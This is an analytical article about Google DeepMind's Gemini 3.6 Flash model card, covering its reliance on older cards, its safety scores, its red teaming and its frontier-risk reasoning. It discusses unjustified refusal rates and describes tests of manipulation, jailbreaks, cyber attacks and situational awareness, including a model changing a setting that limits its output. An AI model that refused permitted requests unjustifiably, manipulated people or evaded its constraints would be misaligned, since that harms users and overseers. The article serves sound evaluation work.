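# Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.6 Flash model card (July 2026)

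## What is the Gemini 3.6 Flash model card, and what does it leave to other documents?

Gemini 3.6 Flash is a general-purpose AI model from Google that takes in text, images, audio and video and answers in text. Google released it on 21 July 2026, according to Google Cloud's product page, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published a model card with the release, also titled *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). A model card is a short document that describes a model's uses, limits, test results and safety measures. In this one, Google DeepMind concludes that the model is unlikely to reach any Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of capability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Most of the tests behind that conclusion, and nearly all of the description of how Google built the model, are in other documents, some of them eight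 months older.

### The model and its release

Google calls the lighter, cheaper models of a Gemini generation Flash and the larger ones Pro. The launch post, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, presented three models at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is even cheaper than 3.6 Flash. Google reserved Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, for governments and trusted partners.

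Google built 3.6 Flash on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a model from May 2026, and marketed it largely on cost. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At launch, a million output tokens cost $7.50, down from $9.00 for 3.5 Flash. According to Google, the new model also used 17% fewer output tokens on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Together, the lower price and lower token use reduce the cost of output on that index by about 31%. Input tokens still cost $1.50 per million.

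Google did not release a Pro model that day. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but it was several weeks late and Google gave no new date, according to Reuters' *Google updates lightweight Gemini models, but flagship still delayed* (2026). The delay matters for the card because Google's most capable general model was still Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, and Google DeepMind based its conclusion about severe risk on tests of that older model.

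By November 2026, Google had released newer models. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite* lists 3.6 Flash as a previous-generation release that remains available. UA.News' *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen to replace Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the successor to 3.8 Flash, which was the last of the Flash models that followed 3.6 Flash.

### What the card contains

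Google's model cards all open by stating that they provide essential information, including known limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google also promised a detailed technical report once for each model family. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the first in the Gemini 3 series, omits that promise and states instead that it contains more information about the model family than earlier cards did. That card has since become the base document for the series.

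The Gemini 3.6 Flash model card has 21 entries with headings. Eight of them only refer readers to the previous model's card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published in May. The table shows how the content is divided.

| Part of the card | What the card itself holds | What the reader has to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Model information | Description; inputs of up to 1 million tokens; outputs of up to 64,000 | Architecture |
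| Model data | Nothing | Training data and how Google processed it |
| Implementation | Nothing | Hardware and software |
| Distribution | Six products through which Google offers the model | Terms of service |
| Evaluation | Prices and results on eight benchmarks, with five rival or older models for comparison | Test methods, on a separate web page |
| Intended use and limitations | Suggested uses; a few limitations; a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 | Acceptable use; further limitations |
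| Ethics and content safety | Changes in five automated scores; a summary of red teaming | Evaluation approach; safety policies |
| Frontier safety | The conclusion on CCLs and the reasoning for it | Results for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Risks and mitigations | Two sentences on stronger safeguards and fewer refusals | Mitigations for the series |

Some of the card's text is also reused from the May card. The suggested uses ("agentic workflows, coding tasks, and multi-week enterprise processes") match word for word. The paragraph on red teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output, differs mainly by adding that the testers belong to Google's Trust & Safety organisation. The frontier safety paragraph is also nearly a copy, with the model's name changed. Readers learn little about 3.6 Flash from the repeated wording, although Google DeepMind presumably checked that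 it still applies.

The only new information is the benchmark results, the changes in the automated safety scores, the knowledge cutoff, and the announcement that Google had strengthened its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber misuse. The list of channels for 3.6 Flash omits AI Mode in Google Search, which Google DeepMind had listed for 3.5 Flash.

### Following a reference to its end

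Take the safety policies, the rules on what the model should not produce. They matter because two of the automated scores in the July card measure how often the model breaks them in answers to text and to images, and a third does the same across languages. Under "Safety Policies" a reader of the 3.6 Flash card finds a reference to the 3.5 Flash card. The same heading there leads to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), of December 2025, and from there to the Gemini 3 Pro card of November 2025. After three steps, in the fourth document, the text appears. Google DeepMind names six kinds of content that the policies aim to prevent:

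- material related to child sexual abuse and exploitation
- hate speech
- dangerous content, such as promotion of suicide or instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm
- harassment, such as encouragement of violence against people
- sexually explicit content
- medical advice that runs contrary to scientific or medical consensus

Finding the evaluation approach and the architecture takes the same three steps. The evaluation approach comprises automated and human tests during and after training, red teaming by specialists outside the development team, automated red teaming, and ethics and safety reviews before release. Gemini 3 Pro is a sparse mixture-of-experts model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token, so a very large model needs less computation to run. Finding the hardware and software takes only two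 steps, because Google DeepMind repeated that information in the Gemini 3 Flash card. Google trained the model on its own Tensor Processing Units, with the programming tools JAX and ML Pathways.

This arrangement makes sense for a series like this one. Google built 3 Flash on 3 Pro, 3.5 Flash on 3 Flash and 3.6 Flash on 3.5 Flash, and a policy on hate speech need not change because a model gets better at reading charts. If every card repeated the inherited text, the few new figures would be harder to find, and Google would have to keep several copies of each policy consistent. Frequent releases strengthen the case. Gemini 3.7 Flash followed on 13 August, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026), and 3.8 Flash three weeks later. In *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, Shao (2026) counted 3.8 Flash as the fourth.

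Following the references takes time, and few people will open four documents to find a list of six items. A bigger problem is that the last document describes a different model, Gemini 3 Pro. This hardly matters for the safety policies, which belong to the company and not to any one model, but it matters for the training data. Google DeepMind described the data in November 2025 in broad categories: public web documents, code, images, audio and video, licensed data, data from users of Google's products, and synthetic data from AI systems. Gemini 3 Pro had a knowledge cutoff of January 2025. The cutoff for 3.6 Flash is March 2026, four months after Google published that description, so the model must have learned from material that did not exist when Google wrote it. The categories may well still hold, but a reader cannot tell whether Google added a source or changed the mix.

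Copying and linking between cards cause two smaller problems. The training data entry in the 3 Flash card refers to the dataset "for Gemini 3 Pro Image", a different model, apparently because the text was copied from another card. Google also reserves the right to update its cards, and the references link to a card rather than a dated version of it. An edit to the Gemini 3 Pro card would therefore also change the description of 3.6 Flash, and the July card would not show the change.

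### Where the evidence on severe risk stands

For severe risks, the 3.6 Flash card refers the reader to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026), which has a table with a short result for each kind of risk. That card links to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) for more detail on the tests and mitigations. The report explains at some length how Google thinks an attacker might use a model and how Google tested for that. For biological and chemical weapons, for example, the methods included multiple-choice and open-ended questions, expert red teaming and exercises by outside testers.

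This route has only two steps, but old text is a bigger problem on it. The only document that explains the methods in depth is about Gemini 3 Pro, which is neither the new model nor the one on which Google DeepMind based its conclusion about the new model. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had already called the February card "thin" in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, and complained that Google had run the frontier tests without giving details. That is a little harsh, since the table does contain some figures, but he is right that readers can check little. Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed* reported that Google announced in November 2026 that it would discontinue Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may make checking even harder, because outsiders need access to both models to compare them.

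### The Frontier Safety Framework

These documents are based on Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for testing its models for severe risks and mitigating them. Google published the first version in May 2024. Version 3.1, in force when 3.6 Flash came out, dates from 17 April 2026 and covers four risk domains. Google has set one or more CCLs for each domain, and in two of them it has also set a Tracked Capability Level (TCL), a lower threshold for risks that are significant but less than severe.

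| Domain | The risk | CCLs | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | A model helps someone develop, prepare or carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | Uplift level 1 | CBRN uplift |
| Cyber | A model helps someone develop, prepare or carry out a cyber attack | Uplift level 1 | None |
| Harmful manipulation | Someone misuses a model's power to change beliefs and behaviour, with harm on a large scale | Level 1 (exploratory) | None |
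| Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Models that speed up or automate AI research, or that work against human control, reduce society's ability to manage AI risks | Acceleration level 1; automation level 1 | Stealth and situational awareness |

To set a CCL, Google identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then determines the minimum capability a model would need for them. For example, a model reaches the CCL called CBRN uplift level 1 if it gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Uplift" means added ability to do harm, "reference scenarios" are specific courses of events that Google has worked out for its assessment, and "additional" means relative to a world without generative AI. Correctly answering dangerous questions or saving a would-be attacker time on web searches does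 not meet the definition unless it raises the expected harm to the stated scale.

The corresponding TCL covers the same actors and scenarios, but the harm is "significant but not severe". Distinguishing the two levels of harm is a matter of judgement. The Framework's glossary gives no number of deaths or amount of damage that separates them, and Google acknowledges elsewhere in the Framework that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Google introduced TCLs in April 2026, after the February card and the November report that supply the evidence, and the 3.6 Flash card does not mention them.

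Google DeepMind tests models only at intervals, so it sets alert thresholds a little below the CCLs to warn it before a model reaches one. It calls the gap a "safety buffer". If a frontier model stays below the alert threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the CCL. If a model crosses the threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan, which usually means mitigations but may also mean moving the threshold. In the cyber domain, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to cross the alert threshold, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind judged that none of the three reached the CCL.

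Under the Framework, a model that reaches neither a TCL nor a CCL counts as an acceptable risk for release. If a model reaches a TCL or CCL for misuse, Google can release it only after judging that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. At a CCL, Google must also support that judgement with a safety case, a written argument that others can assess.

Google requires a full round of tests, called a critical capability assessment, before it first deploys a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind uses the wording of the first condition in the July card, writing that 3.6 Flash shows no such capabilities or increases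 over Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Framework's domains.

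## What do the automated safety scores and the red teaming show?

Google DeepMind also tests for much less severe harms by checking whether a model follows the company's content policies, such as those on hate speech and medical advice. The July card reports changes in five automated scores and summarises red teaming by people. Both suggest that 3.6 Flash is about as safe as Gemini 3.5 Flash, or somewhat safer. How much safer is unclear, because Google published only the differences between the two models' scores, not the scores themselves.

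### The five automated scores

| Test | What it measures | Better direction | Change from 3.5 Flash, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text safety | Breaches of the safety policies in answers to text | Down | -1.35 (better) |
| Multilingual safety | Breaches of the safety policies across several languages | Down | -5.45 (better) |
| Image-to-text safety | Breaches of the safety policies in answers to images | Down | 0 (no change) |
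| Tone | How objective the model's tone is when it refuses | Up | -3.31 (worse) |
| Unjustified refusals | Refusals of borderline requests that the model could have answered safely | Down | +0.25 (slightly worse) |

The directions were a useful addition, because the May card for 3.5 Flash marked better and worse results only by colour. The refusal score evidently counts failures, but Google's description of the test is still confusing. It refers to the model's "ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe", which would normally mean that a higher score is better.

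Google DeepMind concludes that 3.6 Flash "outperforms" its predecessor on content safety and across languages, while keeping unjustified refusals low. It acknowledges "slight regressions in tone" but says these do not affect the model's overall safety.

That is fair if safety means keeping to the content policies, because a badly worded refusal still withholds the harmful answer. But a lower tone score may mean that someone with a legitimate question about drugs or self-harm gets a more judgmental reply. According to a footnote in the card, the score also reflects the model's tone on sensitive topics and its ability to follow instructions while remaining safe. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a Google technical report, states the aim of refusing respectfully and without making assumptions about the user's intent. The fall in tone was also more than twice as large as the gain in text safety, so "slight"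 is a little generous. However, 3.5 Flash had gained 8.9 points on tone over Gemini 3 Flash, and 3.6 Flash probably kept much of that gain.

### What a difference leaves out

The July card doesn't give 3.5 Flash's violation rate on the text test, so readers can't tell how large an improvement a fall of 1.35 points is. If 3.5 Flash broke the policies in 2% of its answers, the fall would bring the rate down to 0.65% and remove about two thirds of the violations. If the rate was 20%, the same fall would bring it to 18.65% and remove only about 7% of them.

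This calculation assumes that the scores are violation rates. Google does not say so explicitly in the July card, which describes the tests as "measuring safety policies". A table in the *Gemini 2.5* technical report supports the assumption, because it uses the label "Policy Violations" for tests with nearly the same names and counts a decrease as an improvement.

If the assumption is right, 3.5 Flash broke the policies in at least 5.45% of its answers on the multilingual test, because 3.6 Flash's rate was 5.45 points lower and a rate cannot be below zero. The true figure was probably higher, since 5.45% would mean that 3.6 Flash never broke the policies on that test. By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate on text safety was at least 10.4%, because Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 10.4 points lower. None of these figures is the rate in everyday use, because the tests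 presumably consist of prompts chosen to provoke violations.

Differences in percentage points are easy to misread as percent changes, even when a publisher labels them correctly. *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025), an AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, described an earlier change of 4.1 points as "4.1% more unsafe text". If the share of unsafe answers rose from 5% to 9.1%, for example, the change would be 4.1 points, but there would be 82% more unsafe answers.

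Google has published absolute rates from automated red teaming before. In the method that *Gemini 2.5* describes, some Gemini models write prompts to provoke a bad answer, others judge the answers, and the attacking models use those scores to improve their next prompts. Gemini 1.5 Flash produced dangerous content in 38.3% of these tests and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 26.9%. The rate of unhelpful answers fell from 9.5% to 6.6%. These figures cannot serve as starting rates for the July scores, because the attacking models adapt to the model being tested and the older models differ from 3.5 Flash. But they give a sense of scale that the July card lacks. Google lists automated red teaming among its methods for the Gemini 3 series, but the July card includes no results from it.

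The model card also omits the number of test prompts, which matters most for the smaller changes. If two models each answer n separate prompts and both break the policies at a rate of about p, chance typically moves the difference between their rates by √(2p(1−p)/n), the standard error. With a rate of 5% and 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about one point, and differences of up to 1.9 points would be consistent with chance. With 10,000 prompts, that margin shrinks to 0.6 points. It is usually narrower if both models answer the same prompts. The multilingual gain of 5.45 points would stand out with 1,000 prompts, but the text gain of 1.35 points might not. The 0.25-point rise in refusals could easily be noise even with 10,000.

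Google reported no change in the image score for 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, although it expects its automated results to vary. The models probably hardly ever fail this test, since frequent failures would make five results of zero change in a row unlikely. If so, the test can no longer detect improvement. However, images were a relative weak spot in the Gemini 2.5 generation, and Google has not published a failure rate that would confirm that the problem is gone.

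### Did the model become safer by refusing more?

A model can avoid every violation by refusing every request, so the safety scores mean little without the refusal score. The *Gemini 2.5* paper reports, for example, that the Gemini 2.0 models broke the policies less often than the 1.5 models but refused many harmless requests. Google then trained the 2.5 models to be more willing to answer.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), a model card published on the same day as the one for 3.6 Flash, shows the same trade-off. Text safety improved by 8.14 points over the previous Flash-Lite model, while unjustified refusals rose by 5.32 points. Google explains that the model is more likely to refuse on sensitive topics "to remain safe".

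Refusals rose by only a quarter of a point for 3.6 Flash. This is the best evidence in the automated results that the improvement is real, because the model does not appear to have achieved it by becoming more cautious on borderline requests. The evidence would be stronger if Google stated whether the refusal test covers the same languages as the multilingual safety test. If the refusal test is mainly in English, the model could have become more cautious in other languages without affecting the refusal score.

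### The review of flagged answers

Automated graders make mistakes, so people at Google review the answers that the graders flag. Google DeepMind reports that these answers were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious", meaning that most were either flagged wrongly or broke a policy, but not badly.

This is reassuring about the worst cases but less informative about the scores, because Google does not give the shares of false positives and mild violations. If most of the flagged answers were false positives, some of the change between the two models may come from wording that triggers the grader less often. If most were mild violations, the scores are sound and the model does break the rules, though not seriously. Google also does not define "egregious" or say how many cases fell outside both groups. Reviewing only flagged answers cannot find violations the grader missed,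 although Google says it keeps refining the tests to reduce those too.

All the Gemini 3 cards discussed here use the same sentence about the review, which appeared a year earlier in *Gemini 2.5*. *Gemini 2.5* also reported that the violations were concentrated in explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content, mostly in creative work such as historical fiction, and that Google saw no increase elsewhere. A similar short summary of findings would have made the July result much easier to judge.

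### The August and September cards

Google repeated the five tests for the next two models. The table combines the July figures with those in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), from August, and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), from September. All changes are in percentage points, and the last column is their sum.

| Test | 3.6 against 3.5 | 3.7 against 3.6 | 3.8 against 3.7 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
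| Text-to-text safety (lower is better) | -1.35 | +1.17 | -0.4 | about -0.6 |
| Multilingual safety (lower is better) | -5.45 | -0.48 | +5.4 | about -0.5 |
| Image-to-text safety (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tone (higher is better) | -3.31 | -0.47 | +0.2 | about -3.6 |
| Unjustified refusals (lower is better) | +0.25 | +0.84 | +1.1 | about +2.2 |

Taken at face value, the sums suggest that by September Google had lost almost all the multilingual gain and more than half of the smaller gain in text safety. Tone had not recovered, and the models had become somewhat more likely to refuse requests they could have answered.

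The sums are only indicative, because Google changes the prompts and graders between cards and warns in each card that the results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Each difference presumably comes from running two models on the same version of a test, so it is valid by itself. Adding the differences is valid only if a point in July measures the same thing as a point in September. Google might, for example, have added harder prompts in languages that 3.8 Flash handles badly. The model could then do 5.4 points worse than 3.7 Flash on the new test but no worse on the July prompts, where it would keep the gain made by 3.6 Flash. Running 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash on the same version would measure the overall change directly, but Google has not published such a comparison.

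The warning also applies to the refusal scores, though their pattern is more regular. Unjustified refusals rose in four Flash cards in a row, starting with 0.8 points for 3.5 Flash, and Google DeepMind described them as low each time. The four rises add up to about three points, much less than the 10.4-point fall it reported for Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025. On this rough count, the models still refuse less than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

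Google DeepMind uses inconsistent language for score changes of nearly the same size. In July it cited a multilingual improvement of 5.45 points as evidence that the new model outperforms the old one. In September it wrote that safety in languages other than English had "regressed slightly", when the score had worsened by 5.4 points. The figures are therefore a more reliable guide than the descriptions.

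### The human red teaming

People can find problems that a fixed set of prompts does not cover. As Google DeepMind described their work for Gemini 3 Pro, Google's Trust & Safety specialists deliberately look for weaknesses in how the model follows the safety policies and meets Google's aims for helpful behaviour. They pass only high-level findings to the developers. The July card does not explain this limit, but *Gemini 2.5* explains why Google takes the same approach in other internal tests. Developers who saw the individual prompts might train a model to pass them without making it safer in general.

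Google DeepMind reports three results for 3.6 Flash:

- On child safety, the model met the thresholds that Google requires for a launch. Google's own experts set these thresholds.
- On the content policies as a whole, including child safety, the model performed similarly to 3.5 Flash or better.
- On possible problems outside the strict policies, the testers compared the model with Gemini 3.1 Pro and found "no egregious concerns".

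The child-safety result is the most meaningful of these because it is the only one Google ties to a required standard. However, Google does not publish the thresholds, so readers can't tell how demanding the test was or how narrowly the model passed.

"Similar or improved" is weaker, since it covers anything from no change to a large gain and does not distinguish between the six policies. Google also used the phrase in September for 3.8 Flash, despite the worse multilingual score. The phrase and the score can both be accurate, as the human testers may have used other prompts or worked mostly in English, but the example shows how little the phrase rules out. Google does not always use it, however. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) described that model's performance only as "similar" to that of Gemini 3 Pro, and no automated score had changed by more than 0.33 points.

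The comparison with 3.1 Pro is harder to interpret. Google gives no examples of the problems its testers looked for outside the strict policies, and the February card reports no results for 3.1 Pro in that area, so there is no published baseline. The phrase "no egregious concerns" also does not rule out less serious ones.

Google gives no figures for the human red teaming, such as the number of testers, the hours they spent or the share of their attempts that succeeded, and doesn't say which languages they used. It also doesn't mention long conversations, although it had named possible degradation over several turns as one of the two main risks of Gemini 3 Pro. The other was jailbreaks, inputs designed to get a model past its safeguards. Google says only that it strengthened the protections against them for CBRN and cyber misuse. The July card also has no results on unfair bias, whereas *Gemini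 2.5* disclosed that Google's models were more likely to make unfounded inferences about people in pictures when those people had lighter skin.

Google names no outside testers for 3.6 Flash either. Under the policy in *Gemini 2.5*, Google brings in independent groups, including subject experts and a government body, when a model has new capabilities or performs significantly better. Google may have decided that 3.6 Flash met neither condition, or it may have used outside testers without reporting it. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, still listed the 3.6 Flash card as last updated on 21 July, so Google had not filled any of these gaps by then.

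## Why did Google conclude that the model was unlikely to reach a critical level?

Google DeepMind did not put Gemini 3.6 Flash through its full round of tests for severe risk. Instead, it reasoned from the results of an older model. In the July card, Google DeepMind makes the argument in three steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro went through the full tests, with results published in February 2026, and reached no CCL.
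2. Gemini 3.6 Flash has no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance over 3.1 Pro in the Framework's domains.
3. Gemini 3.6 Flash is therefore also unlikely to reach any CCL.

Cyber was the one exception, because earlier Gemini 3 models had passed the alert threshold in that domain. Google DeepMind therefore ran additional tests on 3.6 Flash itself and found that it was below the critical capability level.

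This kind of reasoning is safest when the tested model is the stronger one, because a weaker related model can probably do no more. In December 2025, Google DeepMind applied Gemini 3 Pro's results to Gemini 3 Flash, partly because 3 Flash was less capable. In July 2026, it wrote only that 3.6 Flash was not materially better than 3.1 Pro in the relevant domains, not that it was less capable. Its conclusion about 3.6 Flash therefore depends on how reliable that comparison is.

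### What the February tests found

Google DeepMind tested 3.1 Pro mainly in Deep Think mode, in which the model uses more computation on a problem before it answers. Misalignment was still a separate, exploratory domain in version 3.0 of the Framework, which was in force at the time.

| Domain | Result for Gemini 3.1 Pro | Alert threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Accurate and usable information, but not new or complete enough at critical stages to help the relevant actors significantly | No |
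| Cyber | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro, but short of the uplift that defines the CCL | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Odds of changing someone's beliefs up to 3.6 times those of non-AI material, the same as Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| Machine learning R&D | Average score of 1.27 on RE-Bench, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro | No |
| Misalignment | Almost 100% on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently; uneven results on others | No |

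Google explains how the tests work in its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro. For CBRN, experts divide an attack scenario into stages and note what an attacker could find out at each stage with the internet alone. They then try to get something more useful out of the model. Google also uses multiple-choice questions, but it treats the knowledge they cover as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. Experts weigh all the results together instead of relying on any single score.

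The cyber tests are hacking exercises in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text. Twelve hard exercises each test one skill, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability, and 13 newer ones simulate attacks with several stages. The model gets 10 to 200 attempts at each exercise, and one success counts as solving it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard exercises, which put it above the alert threshold. It solved none of the 13 attack simulations, so Google placed it below the CCL. For 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind reported an increase in cyber capabilities but not how many exercises the model solved.

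To measure manipulation by Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran a study with 610 people recruited online. Some talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them and a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read cards with common arguments. Google compared how much each group's opinions changed and how willing they were to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

RE-Bench consists of machine learning research tasks that take human engineers several hours. Google used five of the seven tasks because the other two need internet access, and gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each. A score of 1 means that the model's result matched that of a human-written solution. In one task, 3.1 Pro cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

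An average of 1.27 therefore means that the model beat the human solutions overall, although on most tasks only its best attempt counted. The benchmark's five tasks have clear goals and represent a small part of what researchers do, so the score is less alarming than it sounds. Google also notes that the benchmark is narrow, but uses this to argue that a model with a *low* score is unlikely to speed up AI research much. That argument gets weaker as scores rise. Google has not said where the alert threshold is. In November it called Gemini 3 Pro's score "substantially below" the threshold, and in February it wrote only that 3.1 Pro was below it.

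The misalignment tests check whether a model can notice facts about its own situation and whether it can act without raising suspicion. In one test, the model can finish its task only by finding and changing a setting that limits how much text it can produce at a time. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always succeeded.

Given the alert threshold results and Google's safety buffer, 3.6 Flash could be somewhat stronger than 3.1 Pro in four of the five domains without changing the July conclusion. Google had no such margin left in cyber, which is a good reason for the additional tests.

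### When a later version needs new tests

Google loosened its rule on repeat assessments between the two models. In November 2025, a material increase in performance was enough to require another assessment. Version 3.1 of the Framework requires one only if Google also sees a threat to its reasons for accepting the risk.

There is a sensible case for the change, because a model that has become much better at translation does not need another round of red teaming by weapons experts. But the added condition depends on what Google believes, and outsiders can't check that belief unless Google publishes its reasons.

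Google uses a "material capability change assessment" to decide whether a version has improved enough to matter, usually after a round of post-training (the later training that shapes how a model behaves). Google considers where the model comes from, its size, the kinds of input and output it handles, and its performance on general benchmarks, and compares it with the last version that went through the full tests. Google may then run lighter versions of the severe-risk tests to confirm that the model is still below the thresholds, but the Framework does not require this.

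It is unclear whether 3.6 Flash counts as a later version of 3.1 Pro. The Framework treats two versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Both models descend from Gemini 3 Pro, but on separate branches, and Google DeepMind does not say in the July card whether they share such a run. In the August card for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Google built on 3.6 Flash, Google DeepMind warns that the model's knowledge of some fields stops in January 2025, as it does for the rest of the Gemini 3 family. This suggests that Google added newer material to the original training, so 3.6 Flash and 3.1 Pro may share a run. This may not matter much in practice, because the Framework also allows the same check for models that are not on the frontier.

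Comparing 3.6 Flash with 3.1 Pro was better than comparing it with 3.5 Flash, which had not gone through the full tests either. If Google compared each Flash model only with the one before it, several small gains could add up to a large one without prompting new tests.

### Was there really no material increase?

The benchmark results in the July card cast doubt on the comparison with 3.1 Pro. The table lists most of these results, with 3.5 Flash for reference.

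| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench | Machine learning engineering | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long software engineering tasks | 12% | 37% | 49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Varied coding tasks | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% |
| Terminal-bench 2.1 | Coding in a command-line terminal | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer | 76.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% |
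| GDPVal-AA v2 | Knowledge work (Elo rating) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every benchmark in the card. Some of the gains are modest, but on DeepSWE it scored about four times as high. It leads by 456 Elo points on GDPVal-AA, which under the usual Elo formula means it would win about 93% of direct comparisons with 3.1 Pro. Most of the DeepSWE gain came with 3.5 Flash, but two thirds of the MLE-Bench gain came with 3.6 Flash.

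Google chose these tests, and none of them measures knowledge of biology or chemistry, or the ability to persuade people. Google DeepMind calls 3.1 Pro its "most generally capable model" at the time, and it may well have been stronger in those areas. The benchmark results therefore raise little doubt about Google's conclusion for CBRN or manipulation, but more about its conclusion for machine learning R&D and cyber, which depend heavily on the skills that improved.

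Google could reply that a general benchmark does not test for a specific threat. The CCL for automating AI research requires a model to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. A model could score far above 63.9% on MLE-Bench without being close to doing that. Similarly, in Google's earlier tests, Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than previous models on a set of biology benchmarks, but the red teamers found that it gave attackers minimal help beyond what they could get from the web.

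This is a good reason not to treat the benchmark scores as evidence that 3.6 Flash reached a CCL, but a weaker reason to say there was no material increase, because Google itself uses general benchmarks to look for one. Google DeepMind avoids directly contradicting itself by limiting its statement to performance "with respect to the domains" of the Framework. But whether a jump in coding ability counts as an increase in one of those domains is a judgement about risk, and readers can't see how Google made it. Google could have been clearer by acknowledging that the model had improved a great deal and explaining why it was still well short of the CCLs.

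Google DeepMind refers to "our assessments" without naming a test or giving a score. Even for cyber, it publishes only the conclusion, not how many exercises 3.6 Flash solved, whether the model completed any of the whole attacks, or whether it was above the alert threshold, as its predecessors were.

The card mentions no additional tests for machine learning R&D, although the published evidence of improvement is clearest there. A new RE-Bench score would have helped a lot and should not have been hard to get. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran each of the five tasks 24 times for two hours, a total of 240 hours of model time, and much of that can run in parallel. Google may have run RE-Bench on 3.6 Flash too, but if so it did not publish the result.

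A similar dispute had arisen over an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which Google released without safety results. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode asked whether he had missed the model's safety documentation, given its "dramatic jump in capabilities". Google held that the increase did not trigger the Framework's requirements. In both cases benchmark scores had risen sharply, and outsiders had to rely on Google's judgement that the rise did not matter for severe risk.

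### The missing Tracked Capability Levels

The July card omits TCLs, which is a gap because the Framework requires more than that a model stay below the CCLs.

The TCL on stealth and situational awareness is defined in almost the same words as instrumental reasoning level 1, an exploratory CCL in version 3.0. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the alert threshold for that CCL, so if the comparison between the two models holds, it covers this TCL too.

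For the CBRN TCL, however, there was no published result to carry over to 3.6 Flash, because the TCL was new in April and the February result concerns only severe harm. That result does not show whether 3.1 Pro could have helped with a less destructive attack.

### The full assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash

Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash only 23 days after 3.6 Flash, and this time it ran the full assessment under version 3.1. Google DeepMind found that 3.7 Flash reached no TCL or CCL.

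This supports the July conclusion better than anything in the July card, because it is safer to infer from a stronger model to a weaker one than the reverse. Google built 3.7 Flash on 3.6 Flash, and the newer model did better on nearly every benchmark in the August card. It scored 65.3% against 48.6% on DeepSWE, and 82.1% against 76.1% on LABBench2, a set of biology research tasks. If 3.7 Flash was below the CCLs, 3.6 Flash very probably was too.

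The result also removes much of the doubt about machine learning R&D. According to Google DeepMind, 3.7 Flash could complete individual coding tasks but could not link them into a whole research project without human help, and it stayed below the alert threshold. The high MLE-Bench score in July therefore probably did not mean that 3.6 Flash was close to automating research, though nothing Google had published at the time showed this.

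The model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, which Gemini 3.1 Pro had not. Red teamers found it modestly more helpful than the web, and some of them got accurate and usable information for every stage of both attack scenarios they tested. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the critical capability level (CCL) because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

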